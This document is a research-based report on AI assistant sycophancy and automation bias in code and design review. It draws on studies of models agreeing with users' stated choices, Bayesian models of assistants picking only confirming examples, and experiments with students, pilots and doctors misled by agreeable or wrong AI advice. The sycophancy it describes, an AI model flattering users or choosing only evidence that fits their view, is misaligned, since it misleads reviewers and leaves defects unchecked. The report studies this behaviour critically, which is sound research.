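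The tag "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 percentage points on average compared with the neutral question. Older models mostly agreed slightly more with the tag, and newer ones agreed less. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to -28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to -39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

But the same models agreed more often in response to other cues. The tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 points on average. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points over the neutral question, and it rose in 105 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" but 48 points more often when the user had settled on a choice. Parikh concludes that newer models respond to the form of the request, not to the user's wish for agreement.

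The size of the effect also depends on the neutral question. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the neutral question instead, models agreed with it more often, and "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points. When the question named both options, the average effect was only 1.4 points. Two tests of the same model can therefore give different impressions of how sycophantic it is.

Sonnet 5, for example, answered yes to the neutral question 84% of the time, compared with 2% for Sonnet 4.6. The questions covered both options in every pair, so Sonnet 5 must often have called both the better choice. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's report, which is based on different tests. A forced yes or no about a cat's name is also an odd measure of judgement, and Parikh couldn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to answer, so Sonnet 4.6 may have declined to choose.

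None of these decisions has a right answer, so the study measures agreement, not lost accuracy, and a bug gives a model firmer grounds to disagree than a matter of taste does. Still, the results suggest which questions researchers should test on code. Many recent models resist the kind of cue in "this retry is safe, right?", but almost every model agreed more when given the kind in "I've decided to create a new key for each request. Is that safe?", which is also an ordinary way for a developer to ask for a review.

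## How does an agreeing assistant strengthen a judgement already made?

An assistant's agreement can make a reviewer more confident without adding any new information about the code. This happens when the assistant fits its answer to the reviewer's opinion and the reviewer takes that answer as independent evidence. In experiments with the general public, agreeable chatbots left people surer of their views than chatbots that challenged those views. The difference was smaller, and sometimes absent, when agreeable chatbots were compared with neutral ones. Nobody appears to have tested for this effect in professional code reviewers.

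### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths explain how agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. The user in their model gives each possible hypothesis a probability and updates it correctly, by Bayes' rule, as examples arrive. Write d0 for what the user has already seen, d1 to dn for the examples that follow, and h for a hypothesis. The user's belief is then:

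```
p(h | d0, d1, ..., dn)  is proportional to  p(h | d0) × p(d1 | h) × ... × p(dn | h)
```

In words, the user multiplies their old belief in a hypothesis by how well it predicted each new example.

If the assistant takes its examples from the world, this leads to the truth. The logarithm of the example terms comes close to a simple expression as n grows:

```
log p(d1 | h) + ... + log p(dn | h)  ≈  -n × (cross-entropy between the world and h)
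```

The cross-entropy measures how badly a hypothesis predicts data from the world. It is lowest for the true hypothesis, so that hypothesis becomes more probable relative to the others with every example, provided the user considered it in the first place.

A sycophantic assistant instead hears the user's current guess, h\*, and picks examples that the guess would predict. Averaged over the guesses the user might state and the examples the assistant might give, the user's belief doesn't move at all:

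```
average of p(h | d0, d1)  =  p(h | d0)
```

To update, the user divides by the overall probability of seeing the example, which is the sum of p(d1 | h\*) × p(h\* | d0) over all guesses. The assistant produces the example with the same probability, so the two cancel and the result doesn't depend on what the world is really like.

But this average doesn't show how each person's belief changes. Suppose 100 reviewers all think the payment retry is 60% likely to be safe. Sixty tell the assistant that it is safe, 40 tell it the opposite, and each then receives a long run of examples that fit what they said. The 60 end up almost certain that the code is safe, and the 40 almost certain that it isn't. The average belief is still about 60%, and the split would be the same whether or not the code charges customers twice.

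An assistant can strengthen a reviewer's judgement without saying anything false. If a reviewer who thinks the retry is safe asks for cases to check, the assistant can suggest only cases that the code handles correctly and leave out the case where the reply is lost.

### 557 people look for a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The 557 participants, recruited online, saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The chatbot had five versions.

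| Version | How it chose the next sequence | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the guess (2-8-14 for "goes up by two") | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the guess (8-10-12 for "goes up by two") | 8.4% |
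| Default GPT-5.1 | No instruction about sequences | 5.9% |

People who received random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by 56.8 points on average between the first and last rounds, because most of them learned that their guess was wrong without finding the rule. With the default chatbot, confidence rose by 5.4 points, although 94% of the final guesses were wrong. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 20.6 with disconfirming ones.

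The confidence results support the model well. Even among people who never found the rule, confirming examples raised confidence by 10.5 points and disconfirming ones lowered it by 15.8.

The results on discovery are less clear. The most direct test of the theory compares confirming with disconfirming examples, and the 5.7-point gap between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The paper also reports that the default and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent on discovery, but it counts any difference under 11.9 points as equivalent, and 11.9 points is more than either group's discovery rate.

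Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because each targeted a single guess. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers". A random sequence can rule out several wrong guesses at once, including ones the participant hasn't thought of yet.

Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, so those who stayed may have been the better or more patient solvers. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because if the same 16.1% were missing from the discovery count and all of them would have failed, the random group's rate would fall to about 25%, still roughly four times the default chatbot's.

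The study had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show that the default chatbot was worse than no help. Participants could get new examples only from the chatbot, whereas a reviewer can write their own test.

### How much should a "yes" count?

An assistant's verdict can mislead in the same way as its examples. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A reviewer is 60% sure that the retry code is safe and tells the assistant so. The assistant then says "safe" 95% of the time when the code is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. If it agrees, the reviewer's belief should become:

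```
(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80)  =  0.57 / 0.89  ≈  64%
```

The answer is worth only four percentage points because the assistant would probably have said "safe" anyway.

But suppose the reviewer believes that the assistant says "safe" for 90% of safe code and only 30% of unsafe code. These might be its true rates when nobody has stated an opinion. After the same answer, the reviewer would then put the probability that the code is safe at 0.54 / 0.66, or about 82%.

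The reviewer now asks twice more in different words and gets the same answer. The later answers came from the same model, given the same code and the same stated opinion. If they were certain to repeat the first answer, the correct belief is still 64%. But if the reviewer treats the three answers as independent, they multiply their starting odds of 1.5 by 0.90/0.30, or 3, for each one and reach 40.5 to 1, or about 98%.

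An objection from this assistant would be much more informative. It labels 5% of safe code and 20% of unsafe code as unsafe, so an objection should lower the reviewer's belief that the code is safe from 60% to about 27%. A reviewer who knows that an assistant tends to agree therefore has good reason to take its rare objections seriously.

In practice, nobody tells the reviewer these rates. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated users who had to estimate a chatbot's sycophancy as they talked with it. The users reasoned perfectly, began undecided about a claim, and talked with the chatbot for up to 100 rounds. When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, half of the unsuspecting users became at least 99% sure of something false.

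Far fewer users went wrong if they suspected sycophancy, and restricting the chatbot to true facts also helped. But even with both precautions, users went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot. Users who suspected sycophancy could detect it easily when the chatbot agreed almost every time, so moderate sycophancy misled them more. They also found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made facts up.

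These simulations use arbitrarily chosen settings, and few conversations about a pull request last 100 rounds. Still, the simulations show that an assistant's accuracy alone doesn't protect a reviewer, because an assistant that reports only true things about the code can still choose which ones to mention.

### People become surer and think the chatbot is fair

Real conversations have similar but smaller effects. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Some had short conversations about divisive political topics with a chatbot that validated their views, and others with one that challenged them. The control condition in the first experiment was a chat about owning cats and dogs, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih,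 2026).

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a chatbot that validated people's views raised their certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made their attitudes 2.68 points more extreme. A chatbot that challenged their views made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected.

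To separate the effects of validation and facts, the third experiment had some chatbots offer facts and others only agree or disagree. Agreeing chatbots led to more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones only when the chatbots offered facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths' account, in which a one-sided choice of evidence misleads people. Praise such as "Great catch, this looks solid" may therefore mislead a reviewer less than three accurate reasons why the retry is safe.

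Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Someone who thinks this way won't discount agreement as the 64% calculation requires, and may discount the objections that deserve the most weight.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al.) reports a similar pattern in two experiments on personal disputes. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where most outsiders thought they were in the wrong, and read an AI response that took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. When asked to rate how far they were in the right on a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic response gave ratings about two points higher than the others in the imagined dispute and about one point higher in the real one.

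Participants who used the sycophantic model also trusted its competence 6% more in the imagined dispute and 8% more in the real one, and in both experiments they were 13% more willing to use it again. They described it as objective or fair about as often as others described the non-sycophantic model that way. The version published in *Science* in 2026 extends the work to three experiments with 2,405 people.

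However, the live experiment compared the sycophantic model with one told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", not with a neutral adviser. Some of the one-point difference may come from the non-sycophantic model making people doubt themselves, rather than from the sycophantic one making them surer.

### Much depends on the alternative

Studies that compare a sycophantic assistant with an ordinary or neutral one find less harm. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with a challenging one, but not more certain than those with a neutral one. In a separate experiment, 500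 people tried all three, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

People may also rate an assistant lower for being independent. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy questions with these chatbots rated the objective version less trustworthy than the ordinary one, and less satisfying than any of the other three.

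The objective version lowered people's confidence more often than the ordinary one did, but people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, perhaps because it was already agreeable enough for most people. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's feedback, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly.

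In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the best evidence against the worry about sycophancy. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment, forecasting the stock market and updating a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either with no help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one prompted to be more sycophantic.

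The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it and flattering users in all 30 tasks. Still, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no help. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

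The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no help. Participants also found it less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that there is a limit to how much agreement people want.

This result is compatible with Batista and Griffiths' model, which describes an assistant whose examples contain nothing beyond the user's guess. A real assistant can favour the user's view and still add something the user didn't know. If it says the retry looks well designed but mentions in its fourth point that a lost reply could cause a second charge, the reviewer is better off for having asked. The danger is greatest when the assistant leaves out the one fact that contradicts the reviewer's view.

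Conlon and Schwardmann's results also mean that a rise in confidence isn't harmful in itself, because a reviewer who has learned something should be more confident. The problem is confidence rising more than accuracy, which most of these studies can't measure because questions of politics and personal conflict have no agreed answer.

### Students who debugged with an agreeing chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest technical experiment. Twenty-four undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning each tried to improve two programs that train a model to sort data into two classes. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as failing to shuffle the data. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, and worked with a highly sycophantic chatbot on one and a less sycophantic chatbot on the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

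Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's results with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not distinguishable from no improvement. They asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally often, but with the sycophantic one they spent much more of their time following bad advice. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received code to fix it, and spent several exchanges trying to make that code run.

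The sycophantic chatbot seems to have preserved wrong beliefs more than it strengthened them. Students rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot moved them towards the truth on statements they had got wrong, while the sycophantic one made no significant difference. Students also did not report that the sycophantic chatbot had made them more confident in their ideas.

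Most of the students didn't notice the sycophancy. When interviewers asked how the two chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described nothing related to it, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the program was not overfitting (learning its training data too closely), and the chatbot correctly disagreed. The student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot low on reliability because of it.

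The gap between 49% and 5% is probably larger than it would be with ordinary assistants. A hidden model that had the list of mistakes identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot, so the less sycophantic version had information that an ordinary assistant would usually lack. The study had no group without a chatbot. The researchers also encouraged students to write down their theories first and ask about those. In pilot tests, when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", the two chatbots behaved similarly because there was no opinion to agree with.

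### Are people missing from the research?

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers call models sycophantic without asking how people perceive them. They identify five common ways to measure sycophancy, such as giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", or having another model judge the answers. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the sycophancy. They suggest that researchers without such data use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias".

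The objection was fair for the studies in their review, which date from 2022 to 2024, but it no longer holds for the field as a whole. Cheng and colleagues, Rathje and colleagues, and most of the later studies described here measured how people responded to agreeable models. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* adds a validated way for people to rate sycophancy in a conversation. It also shows that people respond well to sycophancy when its tone is excited but not when it is obsequious.

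The objection still holds for code review. Fahad and colleagues, among others, have shown that a model's verdict on code can shift towards the user's assumption, but they did not observe what a reviewer does with that verdict. Bo and colleagues observed students fixing programs, not engineers deciding whether to approve a colleague's change.

No trial appears to have compared professional reviewers working with more and less sycophantic assistants. The claim that agreement makes them overconfident is therefore inferred from studies of the general public and students. One reason to take it seriously is that Batista and Griffiths' model and Chandra and colleagues' simulation assume only that users don't know how much the assistant's answer depends on their own opinion, not that they are careless or ignorant.

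Professionals may be harder to mislead because they know the system and can check a claim by running the code. Bo and colleagues' students could also run their code, but this helped them little while they were testing the wrong theory. An experienced reviewer can easily simulate a lost reply in the payment service, but only if they think to do so, and they have less reason to when an assistant has just confirmed that the retry is safe.

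## Do these findings hold for senior experts and for design review?

Pilots and doctors also make automation-bias errors, though in two studies of medical images the most experienced readers made fewer of them. Research on code offers little evidence about the effect of seniority. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews had been programming for 11 years on average, but the study of 29 people was too small to show whether the most senior relied on the AI less. No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias among experts who review designs.

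### Pilots and a false fire warning

Skitka's experiment with students left open whether trained pilots would make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* with pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make errors of both omission and commission.

In one scenario, the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

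Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that some pilots also justified the shutdown by falsely recalling several indicators that had confirmed the fire. Mosier argues that experience can contribute to this kind of error, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect. A veteran may recognise the right moment to start descending by looking out of the window, rather than calculating it as a novice does.

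Recognition works less well with cockpit displays, where the same digits can have different meanings. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg. Its crew had apparently meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in another mode, in which a very similar-looking setting made it descend at 3,300 feet per minute.

Heander and colleagues found that code reviewers also rely on recognising familiar situations, so senior reviewers may be open to similar mistakes. A reviewer who has read many correct retry loops could see the key in the payment code and assume it is in the usual place, above the loop. This is only a guess, because the pilots were not reading code.

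The fire scenario included no novices, so it doesn't show that experience makes automation bias worse. A fire warning also requires a quick decision, while a code reviewer can usually take another ten minutes. In a later study that Mosier describes, pilots who met conflicting information took longer and double-checked more, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and made less accurate diagnoses. Experts with a long queue of pull requests may likewise skip checks they would otherwise make.

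### Radiologists at three levels of experience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that tested the effect of seniority directly. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

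In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in brain scans from 20 cases. Each reader judged every case both with and without the AI's marks. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature of an artery as an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
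|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammogram study, experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Accuracy fell by 37 percentage points among the very experienced radiologists, compared with 60 points among the inexperienced. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right.

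These drops probably exaggerate the harm compared with having no AI. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study compares wrong advice with right advice. Right advice may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. The suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the later mammograms, which is a high error rate for a tool that people are meant to trust.

The aneurysm study did compare readers with and without AI, and the very experienced readers showed no effect. However, each group provided only 30 ratings per condition, too few to rule out a modest effect.

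Experience may have helped more with the aneurysms because the AI marked a specific spot, which a specialist could inspect and recognise as, for example, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. A suggested BI-RADS rating covers the whole examination and gives the reader less to check. If this explanation is right, senior code reviewers should handle a wrong comment on a particular line better than a wrong overall verdict such as "low risk". Neither study tested this explanation, and these aneurysm results concern false alarms, not aneurysms that the AI missed.

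Whether wrong advice comes from a machine or a person may not matter much, as in the code-review experiment with 385 participants. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed X-rays after reading advice attributed to an AI or a human. Wrong advice misled physicians of all kinds under either label. The researchers point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, and then discuss it. An AI review that appears before the reviewer has read the code reverses that order.

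### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Senior engineers might expect to be safe from automation bias because they know that language models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

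Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The flawed recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect scores in the other three cases, the adjusted loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

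The trial therefore shows that doctors trained in AI can still be misled by flawed recommendations. It doesn't show whether senior doctors were misled less, because the published summary gives no results by experience. It also doesn't show whether doctors given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without AI, since both groups had access to ChatGPT.

Doctors can also read the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, resident doctors, who are still training as specialists, judged breast images alongside a language model's risk estimates. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their BI-RADS ratings, but did impair their decisions about patient care. Residents changed the treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly despite a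 wrong estimate.

A code reviewer could likewise notice that the payment loop creates a new key on each pass but approve the change because the AI called it low risk. An experiment that counts only the defects people notice would not record this error. However, the residents were trainees, and more senior doctors may trust their own reading more when they decide what to do.

### A screening trial with 106,000 women

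A large trial in Sweden found that AI helped radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared screening with and without AI. There were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other (ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms.

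This result doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment, because the two studies used AI differently. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in screening: replacing one of two radiologists, sorting scans by risk, and advising radiologists before they decide. Dratsch and colleagues tested only advice. In the Swedish trial, according to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a scan, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. Part of the benefit may have come from directing radiologists' attention to the riskiest scans rather than from the marks.

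The AI's accuracy also differed. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, while the Swedish trial used a real tool on ordinary screening patients. Fewer than one woman in a hundred had a cancer counted in the trial, so a tool that rated most women as low risk would nearly always be right.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Dratsch and colleagues examined what happened when the AI was wrong, while the Swedish trial counted cancers across all cases. As with Skitka's students, AI can improve the overall result even if radiologists sometimes miss a cancer because the AI gave no warning.

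The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% also suggests a bigger reduction in missed cancers than the trial found. Sensitivity is normally the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

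Those rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. So radiologists with AI found roughly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared until later, if at all, so they would not have counted as misses in this trial. Finding them may still have helped the women.

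To know what its senior reviewers still contribute, a software team would likewise need to count the defects they catch that the AI missed, as well as the total number of defects found.

### Why design review may be more exposed

Design reviewers have no code to run, so they lack some of the checks that help an expert reject bad advice. No test can settle whether the shop should move payments into a separate service, because the answer depends on future traffic and staffing, and on what the team will later want to change.

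Without a test, reviewers often have to judge whether the plan is internally consistent. Mosier calls this "coherence" and contrasts it with "correspondence", or agreement with the facts. In a modern cockpit, pilots can usually infer correspondence from coherence because the instruments are so reliable. A design document offers no such assurance. A consistent plan can still rest on a false assumption, for example that the card processor never completes a charge after the shop stops waiting. An AI review that finds the plan consistent may add little if it relies on the same assumption.

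Feedback on designs also comes late. A bug in the payment loop may show up the first time a reply gets lost, but a poor division between services may not cause problems until the team tries to change one of them a year later. By then, several other decisions could also have contributed, so reviewers get few clear chances to learn whether the AI's design advice is good.

The author's framing matters as well, because the document usually sets out which options the reviewers will compare. Suppose the payment design compares retrying immediately with retrying after a delay. An AI that sees only the document starts from the same two options as the reviewers. They could discuss that choice with it at length without asking whether every attempt should use the same key, or whether the service should first check with the processor what happened to the original charge.

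These are reasons to expect more automation bias and anchoring in design review, but they don't show that either is more common there.

### Software designers defending their own systems

The closest experiment with professional software designers did not involve AI. Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025), in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, studied 20 practitioners, four of them only in a pilot, and 16 students. They recruited pairs of people who had worked on the same system. One member of each pair attended a workshop of about an hour on cognitive biases. Later, each person spent up to 30 minutes alone with a researcher, thinking aloud about how to improve the system's architecture.

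The researchers looked for three biases in what people said:

- Anchoring, here an attachment to the first solution that comes to mind.
- Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.
- Optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance that things will go well.

The researcher who labelled the statements did not know who had attended the workshop.

Among people who had not attended, practitioners averaged 15.8 instances of bias and students averaged 5.3. Borowa and colleagues conclude that practitioners are more susceptible, perhaps because they are attached to systems they have spent years building. One developer refused to consider splitting up a component because the component was part of the design they had settled on with a colleague.

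But by the paper's counts, each practitioner without the workshop also made about 24 arguments for or against a solution, compared with about 8 for each student. Roughly half of the arguments in each group were biased, so the practitioners showed three times as many biases largely because they made three times as many arguments. This comparison gives no sign that experience protected the practitioners from bias, but it also doesn't show that experienced designers reason worse than students.

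The comparison between students and practitioners also does not isolate the effect of seniority. Most of the students had already worked in industry. They discussed finished coursework, which they could criticise freely, while the practitioners discussed real systems that their companies relied on. Borowa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which active software testers showed more confirmation bias than former testers or trained students, which suggests that routine may matter as well as experience.

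The measure of anchoring was broad too. The researchers could count it as anchoring when someone recommended a solution without giving reasons or mentioning alternatives, but an experienced designer may have good reasons and not think to say them aloud. A stricter test would show different people different solutions first and check whether their final choices tended toward the ones they had seen.

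The workshop taught people to list several solutions and to name at least one drawback and one risk of each. Attendees showed 2.8 instances of anchoring on average, compared with 4.1 for their partners, and 23% of their arguments were biased, compared with 50% of their partners'. But one practitioner who attended showed 23 instances of bias, compared with 6 for their partner, perhaps because the attendee rushed through 19 decisions while the partner discussed 9.

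An earlier experiment, *Debiasing architectural decision-making* (Borowa, Jarek and colleagues, 2022), gave a similar workshop to 44 master's students in 12 teams. Reasoning improved in 10 teams, but the study compared a design each team made before the workshop with a different one it made afterwards, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

Listing several solutions could help reviewers look beyond the options in a design document. Neither experiment tested this, because the participants were designing or improving systems themselves, not reviewing someone else's plan.

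### Models that design, without anyone measuring the reviewers

Research on language models in software design has mostly evaluated the quality of the models' designs and answers. Santilli (2026), in *SAKE*, summarises several such studies. In one, Soliman and Keim worked with 14 software engineers to evaluate GPT-3.5's answers about the architecture of HDFS, a system for storing very large files across many computers. The answers covered about 59% of the relevant knowledge (average recall 0.594), and only about 40% of their content was correct (precision 0.395). The engineers rated the answers' quality and trustworthiness as moderate.

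These engineers evidently noticed that something was wrong with the answers. But a trust rating doesn't show whether they would have caught a particular mistake in a real design, or noticed something that GPT-3.5 had left out. The model is also far behind current ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate reviewers' tools are today.

*An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (2025) tested a model as a design partner in Attribute-Driven Design, a step-by-step method that starts from the qualities a system must have, such as speed or security. The model made reasonable decisions, and Santilli describes the resulting architectures as close to established solutions. But the study concludes that a person must review and correct the model's output at every step, and it did not measure how reliably people do so. If a reviewer accepts a wrong assumption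 at an early step, the model may build the later steps on it, and the finished design will look consistent.

The tasks closest to design review have received little attention. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) cites a literature review by Schmid and colleagues, which found little research on whether models can evaluate qualities such as how easily a system can change, or check whether a system follows its intended architecture. Many studies also lacked a baseline for comparison, so even a good design produced with AI wasn't evidence that the AI had improved it.

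Evidence on sycophancy in design review is just as indirect. The code-smell experiment concerned design quality, but it tested two small models on existing code, not people judging a plan.

Most designs have no single right answer, but researchers could test reviewers on plans for real systems that later failed for a known reason. They would give the plans to senior and junior engineers who don't know the history. Some would work alone, some would get an AI review that names the flaw, and others would get one that leaves it out. If engineers with the incomplete review found the flaw less often than those working alone, that would be direct evidence of automation bias in design review. Comparing the senior and junior engineers would show how far experience protects against it.

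## When is relying on the AI's verdict the right choice?

Relying on the AI makes sense when it finds more defects than the reviewer would and the reviewer's own check would add too little to be worth the time. The AI probably does find more defects than the reviewer in many changes today. Whether the reviewer's check is still worth the time depends on whether the reviewer notices what the AI misses, and on how much harm a missed defect would do.

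The first condition alone supports a serious objection to everything said so far about automation bias. A reviewer who defers to a better checker lets fewer defects through, so it seems odd to call that deference a bias.

### A person who finds 60% and an AI that finds 80%

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects. A person working alone finds 60 of them and the AI finds 80. A reviewer who always follows the AI's verdict therefore finds 20 more than they would alone. If a team could use only one of the two verdicts, it should use the AI's.

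But a team can use both. The AI misses 20 defects, and if the person is as good at finding those as any others, they find 60% of them, or 12. Together they find 92:

```
found by either  =  a + (1 − a) × s
                 =  0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60  =  0.92
```

Here a is the share of defects the AI finds, and s is the share of the AI's misses the person finds. Following the AI lets 20 defects through, while two independent checks let through 8.

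The 92% falls if the person and the AI tend to miss the same defects:

| Share of the AI's misses that the person finds | Defects found by either |
|---|---|
| 60% (independent) | 92% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 0% | 80% |

In every row, the person would find 60% of all defects when working alone. Some defects may be hard for everyone. But if the person stopped looking once the AI reported, that is automation bias. The word "bias" is fair when the person could have found 12 more defects and had good reason to try.

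So relying on the AI's verdict can produce a better review than the person would alone, but still lose the benefit of a second check. With an older model, it may not even improve on the person alone. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 found fewer of the injected defects than developers typically found by hand.

### What false alarms add to the cost

An AI that flagged every change would catch every faulty one, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the AI flags 80 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 900 sound changes, it raises 90 false alarms. More than half of its 170 warnings are then wrong, even though it is right about 90% of the sound changes.

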